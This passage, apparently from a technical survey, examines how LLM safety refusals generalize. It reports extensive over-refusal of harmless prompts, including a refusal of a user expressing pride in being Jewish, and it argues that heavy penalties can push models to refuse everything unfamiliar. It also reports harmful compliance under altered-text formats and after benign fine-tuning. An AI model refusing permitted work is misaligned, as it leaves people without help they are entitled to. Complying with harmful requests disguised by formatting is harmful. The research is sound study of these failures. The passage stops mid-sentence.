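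In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by weights, then adds biases that are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, which the training inputs share. An unfamiliar input lies mostly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the accumulated biases came close to the best constant output. However, they prove that in a simplified network, the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the overall mix of labels only if those examples have the same mix.

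The evidence for language is limited. Only one data set, a collection of Amazon reviews, contained text, and the model used for it was DistilBERT, which is very small by current standards. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

### When each theory applies

Rocha and colleagues argue that each theory is right under different conditions. A network continues the trend if its output has no limit, its inputs have few dimensions, and it doesn't use normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. A classifier that outputs probabilities can't diverge in the same way, and with normalization and high-dimensional inputs it tends towards the constant output. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant output more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one.

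Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove part of this for infinitely wide networks. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it is too loose to predict any particular output. In their experiments, small networks without normalization continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off.

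Language models use normalization and output probabilities, so the constant theory is the more natural starting point for refusals. But an output can level off without returning to the training average. Rocha and colleagues trained a network on $x^2$ over a range where its average is 3 and its maximum is 9. The network used sigmoid units, which limit each unit's contribution, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other. A refusal score could likewise level off above or below the cut-off.

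### The base-rate prediction

Let $r$ be the share of training examples in which the response is a refusal, and let $c$ be the refusal probability of a model that ignores the prompt. Its average training loss is

$$-r\log c-(1-r)\log(1-c).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c=r$. If 5% of the examples are refusals, the best constant refusal rate is 5%, so the model answers 95% of unfamiliar prompts, harmful or not. If half the examples are refusals, it refuses half of them. For Olmo 3's Instruct model, whose fine-tuning data is 5.1% safety prompts, the predicted refusal rate on unfamiliar prompts would be at most about 5%.

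The theory therefore predicts that, on unfamiliar prompts, the refusal rate should match the share of refusals in the training data and the harm gap should be zero, because the refusal rate is constant regardless of harm. Several complications affect only the first prediction.

A model that ignores its prompt should refuse about as often as refusals appear in its training data if it samples responses according to their probabilities. But many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and refusals are worded much more alike than ordinary answers. If refusals get 5% of the probability and half of them share a stock opening, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's do, that opening gets about 2.5%, more than any single opening of an ordinary answer. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so the outcome also depends on how common each first word is. Still, such a model could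 refuse every prompt even though refusals are rare in its training data.

The default may also depend on only some of the training examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both familiar questions, which the pretrained model could answer, and unfamiliar ones, which it could not. Two of their training sets differed only in the answers to the unfamiliar questions, which were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one set and split between B and C in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training set.

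In another comparison, two models were trained on equal numbers of "I don't know" responses. One was trained to give them only on unfamiliar questions, and it gave them more often as test questions became less familiar. For the other, the responses were spread randomly across the training questions, and familiarity made no difference to how often it gave them. The overall rate of "I don't know" responses in training was the same for both models, so it can't explain their different defaults.

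Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples has 5,000 refusals. Suppose also that 1,000 of the examples have unusual formats, and 800 of those are refusals because the people who wrote odd prompts were mostly imitating attackers. The base rate of refusal is then 5% overall but 80% for unusual formats. The refined theory therefore predicts that the model will refuse most prompts in a new format, which is the opposite of the simple prediction.

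This extension is uncertain because Kang and colleagues studied questions beyond the pretrained model's knowledge, whereas the model can handle prompts in the coverage gap. Fine-tuning may affect the model's responses to these two kinds of unfamiliar prompt differently.

Reinforcement learning changes the default again, because the best constant response depends on rewards as well as frequencies. In the 2024 experiments, a model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so guessing at random among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

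Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct response, loses 1 for refusing a harmless prompt and loses 4 for answering a harmful one. If a share $h$ of the unfamiliar training prompts is harmful, always refusing them scores $2h-1$ on average and always answering scores $1-5h$. Always refusing scores higher once $h$ exceeds 2/7, about 29%. A developer who penalizes harmful answers heavily can therefore produce a model that refuses everything unfamiliar, whether or not they intend to.

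### The default that pretraining supplies

The constant theory describes networks that learn from scratch. Its mechanism requires the signal from an unfamiliar input to fade, but a prompt in the coverage gap is familiar from pretraining, so its signal should stay strong. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has some tendency to refuse or answer each prompt. Let $s_0(x)$ be the log-odds of refusal before safety training, and write the log-odds afterwards as

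$$s(x)=s_0(x)+\Delta(x),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the change due to training. If $\Delta$ fades to zero far from the safety data, the model returns to its earlier behaviour, whatever the share of refusals in fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ levels off at a positive constant, the odds of refusal rise by the same factor for every unfamiliar prompt.

Suppose the base model would refuse 30% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 2% of harmless ones. If English safety training has no effect on Swahili, those rates stay the same. If it instead multiplies the odds of refusal by 10, they become 81% and 17%, and the harm gap grows from 0.28 to 0.64, although the training taught the model nothing specific to Swahili.

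According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), how a response opens strongly affects which requests a base model refuses. Some openings led the model to refuse both safe and unsafe requests, while another brought it closer to the selective refusals of fine-tuned models. So pretraining supplies several possible defaults, and the context helps select one.

*Response Tuning* (An and Kim, 2024) tests this more directly by fine-tuning models on responses alone, without the prompts. The training data doesn't show which requests the refusals belong to, so the most a model can learn from it is the best-fitting distribution of responses that is the same for every request. The models still refused unsafe requests and responded helpfully to others. Their ability to tell the two apart must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning made refusals more likely.

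The effect of later fine-tuning on harmless data is also hard to explain by base rates. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless data, general instructions and narrow tasks such as school mathematics. Neither kind is meant to teach refusal, so the base-rate theory predicts similar damage from both. But fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction set, weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Most of the task data changed compliance by only a few points, with exceptions such as a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. A plausible reason is that general instructions look more like harmful requests, so learning to answer them carries over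 to harmful ones. A simple classifier could still detect harmfulness in the models' activations after their refusals had weakened.

### Matched prompts in plain and altered text

Testing the constant theory requires both harmful and harmless prompts, because its firmest prediction is about the difference between them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching themes, in plain text and in altered formats. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, with the harm gap in brackets.

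| Model | Plain text | First altered format | Second altered format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 / 10 (+0.82) | 99 / 99 (0.00) | 59 / 41 (+0.18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 / 11 (+0.81) | 91 / 30 (+0.61) | 86 / 9 (+0.77) |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 / 16 (+0.79) | 93 / 48 (+0.45) | 44 / 6 (+0.38) |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 1 (+0.37) | 91 / 63 (+0.28) | Unreadable to the model |

In the first format, Llama refused harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate, as the constant theory predicts. But that rate was 99%, and refusals probably make up a much smaller share of its training data. The other three models refused more harmless prompts than before but still refused harmful ones more often. Qwen's harm gap shrank by a quarter, and Mistral's shrank by too little to rule out chance.

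A test with only harmful prompts would have missed nearly all of this. The four models' refusal rates on harmful prompts ranged from 38% to 95% in plain text but only from 91% to 99% in the first format. On harmless prompts, the rates ranged from 1% to 16% in plain text and from 30% to 99% in the first format. Mistral would have seemed much safer in the first format because its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose from 1% to 63%.

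The results from the second format show that the models have no single default response to unfamiliar text. Llama refused 99% of harmless prompts in one format and 41% in the other. Tülu refused far too many harmless prompts in the first format, but in the second it answered more than half of the harmful ones and refused fewer harmless ones than in plain text. An unfamiliar format can therefore push the same model towards refusing everything or towards answering everything, and a theory based only on how rare the format is in the safety data can't predict which.

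Poor comprehension doesn't explain these gaps. The models could decode most prompts in the first format, and all except Mistral could decode the second. They decoded harmful and harmless prompts about equally well, except for Tülu in the first format (88% and 78%). That difference is too small to explain Tülu's results.

The samples are small, so differences below about 15 percentage points may be noise. The judge also classified a response as a refusal if it merely repeated the prompt, but such repetition had little effect on the results for the first format. All the tests used greedy decoding, which can turn a small change in probability into a different response.

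### What the surrounding template does

Tests with altered text usually also put each prompt inside a fixed template, so they change the input in two ways at once. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues sent unaltered prompts in the template for the first format. The table shows the harm gap in each condition.

| Model | Plain prompt | Template with unaltered text | Template with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
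| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

For Llama, the template caused most of the loss, raising refusals of harmless prompts from 10% to 83% even though the request stayed fully readable. For Qwen, the altered text caused the loss, and the template made almost no difference. For Mistral, the two changes had opposite effects. A distance measure based only on how strange the text looks would have missed the main cause of Llama's failure.

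Language models may treat a familiar request inside an unfamiliar template as a new combination of two parts. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied how small language models predict the next word when the latest word clashes with the rest of the sentence. They compared two simple predictors, one that used only the latest word and one that used only what came before it. A combined probability proportional to $p_1^{a}\,p_2^{b}$ generally matched the models better than either predictor alone, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two predictors' probabilities and $a$ and $b$ set how much each counts.

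If a template and a request combine in this way, the template multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request. Llama's odds of refusing a harmless prompt rose from 0.11 to 4.9, a factor of 44. The same factor would raise its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 93% to 99.8%, and the measured rate was 99%. For Tülu, the same calculation gives 99.1%, and the measured rate was 98%. So the template may have made both models more likely to refuse without making them worse at recognizing harm. The harm gap still shrinks because the refusal rate on harmful prompts was already high and can rise only slightly.

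The calculation works less well for Mistral. It predicts an 89% refusal rate on harmful prompts in the template, but the measured rate was 60%. However, the starting rate for harmless prompts is based on a single refusal. The calculation also fails for Qwen with altered text. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11% to 33%, which implies a 98% refusal rate on harmful prompts, but the measured rate was 88%. The altered text probably made harmful and harmless prompts harder for Qwen to tell apart, because a general increase in caution can't produce that combination of rates.

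To get a more direct answer, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harm from the models' activations on plain prompts. It seemed to work almost perfectly on altered prompts, but it had been trained on the plain versions of those same prompts. When they held those prompts out, the classifier did worse on altered text than on plain text, and they withdrew the original result. It remains unclear whether the models lose information about harm in altered prompts or keep it but fail to use it.

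### The gap that post-training did not close

Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so Zhang and colleagues could follow the harm gap from fine-tuning through preference training to reinforcement learning, with the same base model throughout.

| Stage | Plain text | First altered format | Difference in harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 / 45 (+0.55) | 99 / 79 (+0.20) | 0.35 |
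| Preference training (DPO) | 96 / 17 (+0.79) | 90 / 61 (+0.29) | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 / 16 (+0.80) | 94 / 48 (+0.46) | 0.34 |

The later stages improved the model by about the same amount in both formats, so the difference between the formats hardly changed. Most of the gain came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. As the harm gap in the altered format more than doubled, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

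The fine-tuned model's refusals are further evidence against the simple base-rate prediction. Most of its training data were ordinary tasks, yet it refused 79% of harmless prompts in the altered format. It also refused 45% of harmless prompts in plain text, so part of the problem was a general tendency to refuse, which later training reduced.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance across models

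Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones. If the models recognized harm equally well and differed only in caution, those that refused more harmless prompts would answer fewer harmful ones. Five of the models had widely different combinations of the two rates on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to measure over-refusal.

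| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that led to unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

More caution reduces errors on harmful prompts but increases over-refusal, while better recognition of harm can reduce both. Suppose a model's harm scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed, with averages four standard deviations apart. A cut-off midway between the averages gives a 2.3% error rate on each kind of prompt. Moving it one standard deviation towards the harmless average lowers the error rate on harmful prompts to 0.1% but raises over-refusal to 16%. If the averages are only two standard deviations apart, a midway cut-off gives 16% on both. Across models, differences in caution therefore produce a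 negative correlation between the two error rates, and differences in recognition produce a positive one. If models differ in both, the correlation can be near zero even though each model faces a trade-off.

With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The two automated judges in the audit agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were unsafe, so the harmful compliance figures are less certain. Most of the prompts were in ordinary text, so the audit is better evidence of how models differ than of how any of them extrapolates.

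The audit's over-refusals suggest that single words can affect a model's response as much as a template does. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same set. Llama-3-8B refused a user who only expressed pride in being Jewish. If such words appeared in the safety data mostly in hateful requests, the models could have learned to refuse more often whenever a prompt contains them.

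The frontier models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of over-refusal, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts written to provoke refusals. Some refusals came from a separate classifier. On a hard version of OR-Bench, it blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the total. The classifier has its own training data, so its coverage gaps may differ from the model's.

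## Measured shift compared with measured refusal failures

Few studies measure both how far test prompts lie from a model's safety data and how often the model then fails. Kumar and colleagues did so in May 2026. They used versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that other developers had altered to remove refusals, so that the models would learn to refuse mainly from data the researchers controlled. They applied standard DPO to about 7,400 of the 10,931 preference pairs that survived their cleaning, with three random seeds per model.

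The test prompts came from AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, three public collections of mostly harmful requests. Before retraining, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the prompts, depending on the model and the collection. After standard DPO, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the training and test prompts into twelve categories. Seven of these were rare, each making up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The models failed on 29.7% of test prompts in the rare categories and 16.5% in the other five. The weight in the table is the test share divided by the training share.

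| Category | Training share | Test share | Weight (calculated) | Failure, standard DPO | Failure, reordered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 0.6 | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 1.0 | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 0.9 | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.4 | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 0.3 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
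| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 2.2 | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 2.6 | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 5.6 | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.5 | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

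### What the category shares predict

Kumar and colleagues do not report the quantities used in the theory, which have to be calculated from these figures. As a group, the rare categories have a weight of about 2.8 and the common ones about 0.7. The average squared weight is 1.5, so by the standard formula the effective sample size is two thirds of the training sample, or about 4,900 of 7,400 pairs. Treating all twelve categories separately lowers this to 57%, mainly because malware has such a large weight, but the shift is still mild.

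The change in mix also explains little of the failure rate. If the test prompts had the same category shares as the training data, and each of the two groups kept its measured failure rate, the models would fail on 18.3% of them. With the actual test shares, the figure is 21.6%. With twelve categories, the rise is only from 19.2% to 21.6%. (The 23.5% average differs slightly because it gives each collection equal weight.)

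If the rare categories had failed only as often as the common ones, the overall failure rate would have been 16.5% instead of 21.6%. On this comparison, mismatched generalization could account for about five percentage points, and most failures would remain even if every category were covered as well as the common ones.

Even the five points are uncertain, because training share is a poor predictor of failure for individual categories. Across all twelve categories, the rank correlation between training share and failure is only −0.20. The models never failed on child sexual abuse, the rarest category in training, but failed on more than half the prompts in the "other" category, which was fairly common. Without those two categories, the correlation is −0.78. There are reasons to exclude them, since pretraining may already make models unusually likely to refuse prompts about child sexual abuse,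 and it is unclear what counts as a failure on "other" prompts that are not clearly harmful. But choosing exclusions after seeing the results can make a weak pattern look strong.

Kumar and colleagues also did not directly measure the source error, which here is the rate of harmful responses to held-out prompts from the training distribution. For these prompts, they instead report how often the model gives the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one. Models trained with standard DPO ranked 11% to 16% of these pairs wrongly, but a model can rank a pair correctly and still write a harmful response of its own. The total effect of moving from training prompts to test prompts is therefore unknown.

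### A bound that allows almost any result

The shift looks far larger on a second measurement. Kumar and colleagues converted each prompt into a vector with a general-purpose sentence encoder and trained a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The AUC was 0.503 for two halves of the training data, but between 0.964 and 0.998 for the training data against each test collection.

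To turn an AUC into a divergence, suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both sets, and let $s$ be the number of standard deviations between the two averages. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \tfrac12\,d=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)-1 .$$

The table gives the resulting estimates beside the failure rates, which are averages over the three models.

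| Test collection | AUC | Half the divergence (calculated) | Failure before retraining | Failure after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.96 | 87.1% | 21.2% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 0.85 | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.80 | 84.4% | 22.1% |

Even if the source error and joint error were both zero, the bound would allow failure rates of 80% to 96%, roughly what the models had before they learned to refuse. The divergence also does not rank the collections correctly by failure rate. AdvBench is the furthest from the training data but has the lowest failure rate. After the same training, Yi failed on 2.1% of AdvBench prompts and Qwen on 45.9%.

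Based on category shares alone, half the divergence would be only 25 points. The effective sample size depends even more on how researchers describe the prompts. Under the same normal model, the average squared weight is $e^{s^2}$, which is about 650 for HEx-PHI and over 15 million for AdvBench. The 7,400 training pairs are therefore equivalent to about 11 examples for HEx-PHI and far less than one for AdvBench, compared with several thousand when the prompts are described only by category.

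A different encoder gave almost the same AUC values, so the result doesn't depend on one particular encoder. But both encoders may pick up differences that hardly matter for refusals. For example, if one set were mostly questions and the other mostly commands, a classifier could separate them even if the requests in both involved the same kind of harm.

### The same data in a different order

Kumar and colleagues then cut the average failure rate from 23.5% to 9.9% without adding any data. Their method, Staged-Competence, ranks the pairs by difficulty. The model answers each prompt before training, and a pair counts as easy if that answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training then moves through the easy, medium and hard thirds of the data. Within each third, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each third, the current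 model becomes the reference model for DPO.

The method changes more than the order, but simpler versions of it help separate the effects of its parts. The averages below use the results for each model and test collection.

| Training method | Difference from standard DPO | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | – | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, with a new reference after each | 19.1% |
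| Sqrt-Competence | A growing pool that starts with easy pairs | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, each with a growing pool | 9.9% |

The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair. The pool grows with the square root of training time. Let $u$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If each batch is drawn uniformly from the pool, the model sees the pair about $2(1-u)$ times as often as under standard DPO. The easiest pairs appear about twice as often, and the hardest almost never appear. In effect, this reweights pairs by difficulty instead of by how common a prompt is in the test data.

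This reweighting can close only part of the gap in category shares. Even if the rare categories contained all the easiest pairs, their share of training would rise from 14% to 26%, still well below their 39% share of the test. The sequential method lowered failure by about four points on average without changing the frequencies. The reduction was clear for LLaMA and Yi but within the variation between seeds for Qwen. Density ratios and divergence depend only on the two sets of prompts, so they predict no change in failure from this method.

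The failure rate fell by 22 percentage points in the rare categories and 12 in the common ones, and Kumar and colleagues emphasize this larger gain where coverage was thinnest. In relative terms, however, it fell by about three quarters in both groups. Illegal activity, the second most common training category, improved by 88%, the same as fraud. The reordering therefore seems to have strengthened refusals generally rather than repaired a weakness specific to rare categories. The models still refused at most about 1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they had not started refusing everything.

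### Other explanations for the pattern

Some categories may be harder for reasons unrelated to coverage. Requests about fraud or political campaigning often resemble ordinary business writing, while requests for violence tend to be explicit. The published category results don't include failure rates before retraining, or a model trained on a different mix, which would show whether fraud failures fall when fraud becomes common in the safety data.

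Errors by the judge could also produce part of the pattern. GPT-4o-mini cleaned the training pairs, assigned the categories and judged the responses, so a consistent error on one subject could affect all three. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, half of which it had labelled harmful. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had missed a harmful response. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their method is, if anything, larger than they report.

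That conclusion depends on how the judge's errors arise. If the judge misses a fixed share of harmful responses, the corrected failure rates are about 26% for standard DPO and 10% for the reordered version, and the benefit of reordering grows from 14 points to 16. If a fixed 13% of its "safe" verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, the corrected rates are about 33% and 22%, and the benefit shrinks to 12 points. The second correction probably overstates the failure rate of the reordered models, because the sample also included responses from models without safety training.

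Judges are also less reliable on some subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on violence and similar harms, and on regulated matters such as financial advice. The judges were more consistent on violence and similar harms. On regulated matters, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, while GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave all of them the same verdict in all six languages. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, unqualified professional advice is among the rarest training categories and among those with the most recorded failures. Unreliable judging can also affect comparisons between models, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges validated on one model's responses do worse on another's.

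Differences between models matter at least as much as differences between categories. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the same data, the larger ones failed more often under standard DPO. The reordered version's advantage grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. This comparison used one seed, and the 8-billion-parameter model came from a different developer than the two smaller ones, so its refusals may have been removed differently. When Kumar and colleagues instead applied standard DPO to the original releases of their three main models, which still had their safety training, the average failure rate was only 2%.

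The effect of sample size also varied by model. Kumar and colleagues took random subsets of the data, which should leave the category shares about the same. With reordered training, Qwen's average failure rate fell from 46% with half the data to 16% with three quarters and 4% with all of it, while LLaMA's stayed between 10% and 12%. A separate set of 45,175 pairs, about four times as large, gave much worse results under standard DPO, with failure rates of 72% for LLaMA and 59% for Qwen. Those pairs covered only 4,617 different prompts, and their labels were probably noisier. These were all single runs, but they suggest that the number of pairs is a poor guide to failure rates unless we also know how varied and accurate the pairs are.

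### Studies that leave out a language or a kind of harm

A stronger test of coverage is to remove part of the safety data on purpose. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with twelve European languages. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed and trained a separate copy in each language, using the same number of harmful prompts each time. Before this training, the model gave harmful responses to 59.4% of test prompts on average. Averaging their results after training gives 3.2% when the training and test languages matched and 10.3% when they differed. Coverage clearly helped, but training in a different language still produced 87% of the improvement that training in the test language did.

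Transfer also depended on direction. The copy trained in English failed on 6% of Latvian prompts, while the copy trained in Latvian failed on 35% of English prompts. The distance between two languages is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference. A likely reason is that the model represents harmful requests better in English, which makes English examples more informative.

The comparison of larger training mixes shows why experiments need to vary the amount of data and the language coverage separately. On six languages with fewer resources, the 8-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 3.3% of the time after English-only training and 6.0% after training in all twelve languages. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the reverse, failing 9.1% of the time after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all twelve. The twelve-language mix contained twelve times as many examples,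 so neither result isolates the effect of coverage. The preferred response in every training pair was also a refusal, and the tests did not measure how often the models refused harmless prompts, so some of the apparent transfer could be general over-refusal.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, left kinds of harm out of the safety training instead. They fine-tuned a helpful but unsafe version of Mistral-7B on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in some runs and only one in others, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with the kind of harm they tested. They made four versions of each run, each with safe responses based on a different ethical outlook. The averages below are over those four versions.

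| Harm tested | No safety training | Varied safety examples | Examples of one other harm only | Share of improvement that transferred (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 10.1% | 39.3% (harassment only) | 67% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 9.1% | 20.5% (illegal acts only) | 86% |

The number of examples stayed the same, so the difference between the middle columns comes from what the examples covered. The responses used in training also mattered. After training on harassment alone, the failure rate on chemical and biological prompts ranged from 32% with the consequentialist responses to 44% with two of the other sets. The test had only 42 chemical and biological prompts and 54 on misinformation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

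Separate safety classifiers can show the same mixture of transfer and failure. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that removing four risk topics from a classifier's training data left its performance about the same on three of them but lowered its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, to 62.2%.

The best evidence that distance itself predicts behaviour comes from training on harmful examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and scored how harmful their answers to 822 unrelated prompts became. For each prompt, they measured the distance between its activations in the original model and the average activations of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance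 and harmfulness after training averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero for the original models. Training had less effect on more distant prompts, as the coverage account would predict for refusals.

These correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and use the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for individual prompts would be worse. For three of the four data sets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself have allowed more harmful answers. The distance measure failed, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07, when Li and colleagues paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to them. A direction in activation space that they fitted to the models' measured harmfulness did better, but fitting it requires testing the trained model first.

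### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would control what the safety data cover and vary the number of examples separately from their share. Researchers would start from a base model with no earlier safety training and choose two regions of prompts, such as two languages or two kinds of harm. They would omit the first region from the safety data for half the models and the second for the other half, so each test prompt would be covered for some models and uncovered for others. A category that is unusually difficult, or that the judge often gets wrong, would affect both halves alike.

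The table gives the number of safety examples from the chosen region in each version of the training data.

| Total safety examples | 0% from the region | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the failure rate depends on the number of nearby examples, the three versions with 100 examples from the region should give similar results, whatever the total. If it depends on their share of the total, results should be similar within each column. If the failure rate decreases down the 0% column, refusals are transferring from prompts outside the region.

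Half the examples in every version should be harmless prompts with helpful answers, both inside and outside the region, so that the overall share of refusals stays constant. After training, the models should complete ordinary tasks in the region about as well as they do elsewhere. Otherwise, a failure to refuse might reflect poor comprehension instead of missing safety data.

Each harmful test prompt should be paired with a harmless one on the same theme, so that the harm gap can distinguish better judgement from general caution. About 200 harmful prompts per region would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%, if the responses were independent. Each version would need several random seeds, since Qwen's failure rate on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately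 for each region and training method.

Researchers should record their distance measures before training any model, using both sentence encoders and the base model's own activations. They should also repeat part of the grid with the data in a different order. If reordering lowers failure in the 0% column as much as adding 1% coverage does, then a theory based only on the two distributions leaves out a cause at least as important as the shift between them.

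## Refusing unfamiliar prompts and choosing new safety data

A developer who finds a coverage gap can make the system decline prompts that fall in it or collect safety data to fill it. Declining comes with a guarantee for any covariate shift, but it mostly burdens people who write in uncommon languages or formats. Collecting new data costs more in labeling, and the number of examples needed to make a difference ranges from a handful to many thousands.

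### Learning with the option to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get around the impossibility theorems by letting the learner abstain. The learner receives $n$ labelled prompts from the source $P$ and $n$ unlabelled prompts from the target $Q$. It returns a rule $f$ and a set $S$ of prompts on which to use it, and abstains on all others. Two rates measure the result:

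$$E_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S\text{ and }f\text{ errs on }x],\qquad A_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S].$$

$E_Q$ is the error rate in deployment, and $A_P$ is the abstention rate on prompts like the safety data. No learner can always keep abstentions low in deployment, because $P$ and $Q$ may not overlap at all. However, the abstention rate in deployment is at most $A_P$ plus the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of prompts. In the worked example with three kinds of prompt, that difference is 30 percentage points.

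The Rejectron algorithm first trains $f$ on the safety data. It then looks for another rule that agrees with $f$ on all the safety data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment prompts. It removes from $S$ every prompt on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining prompts until it finds no such rule. If the set of rules contains the correct policy, that policy is one of the candidates. So if $f$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining prompts, the correct policy would disagree with $f$ on those prompts, and the search would continue.

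With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives $E_Q\le 2\epsilon$ and $A_P\le\epsilon$ for

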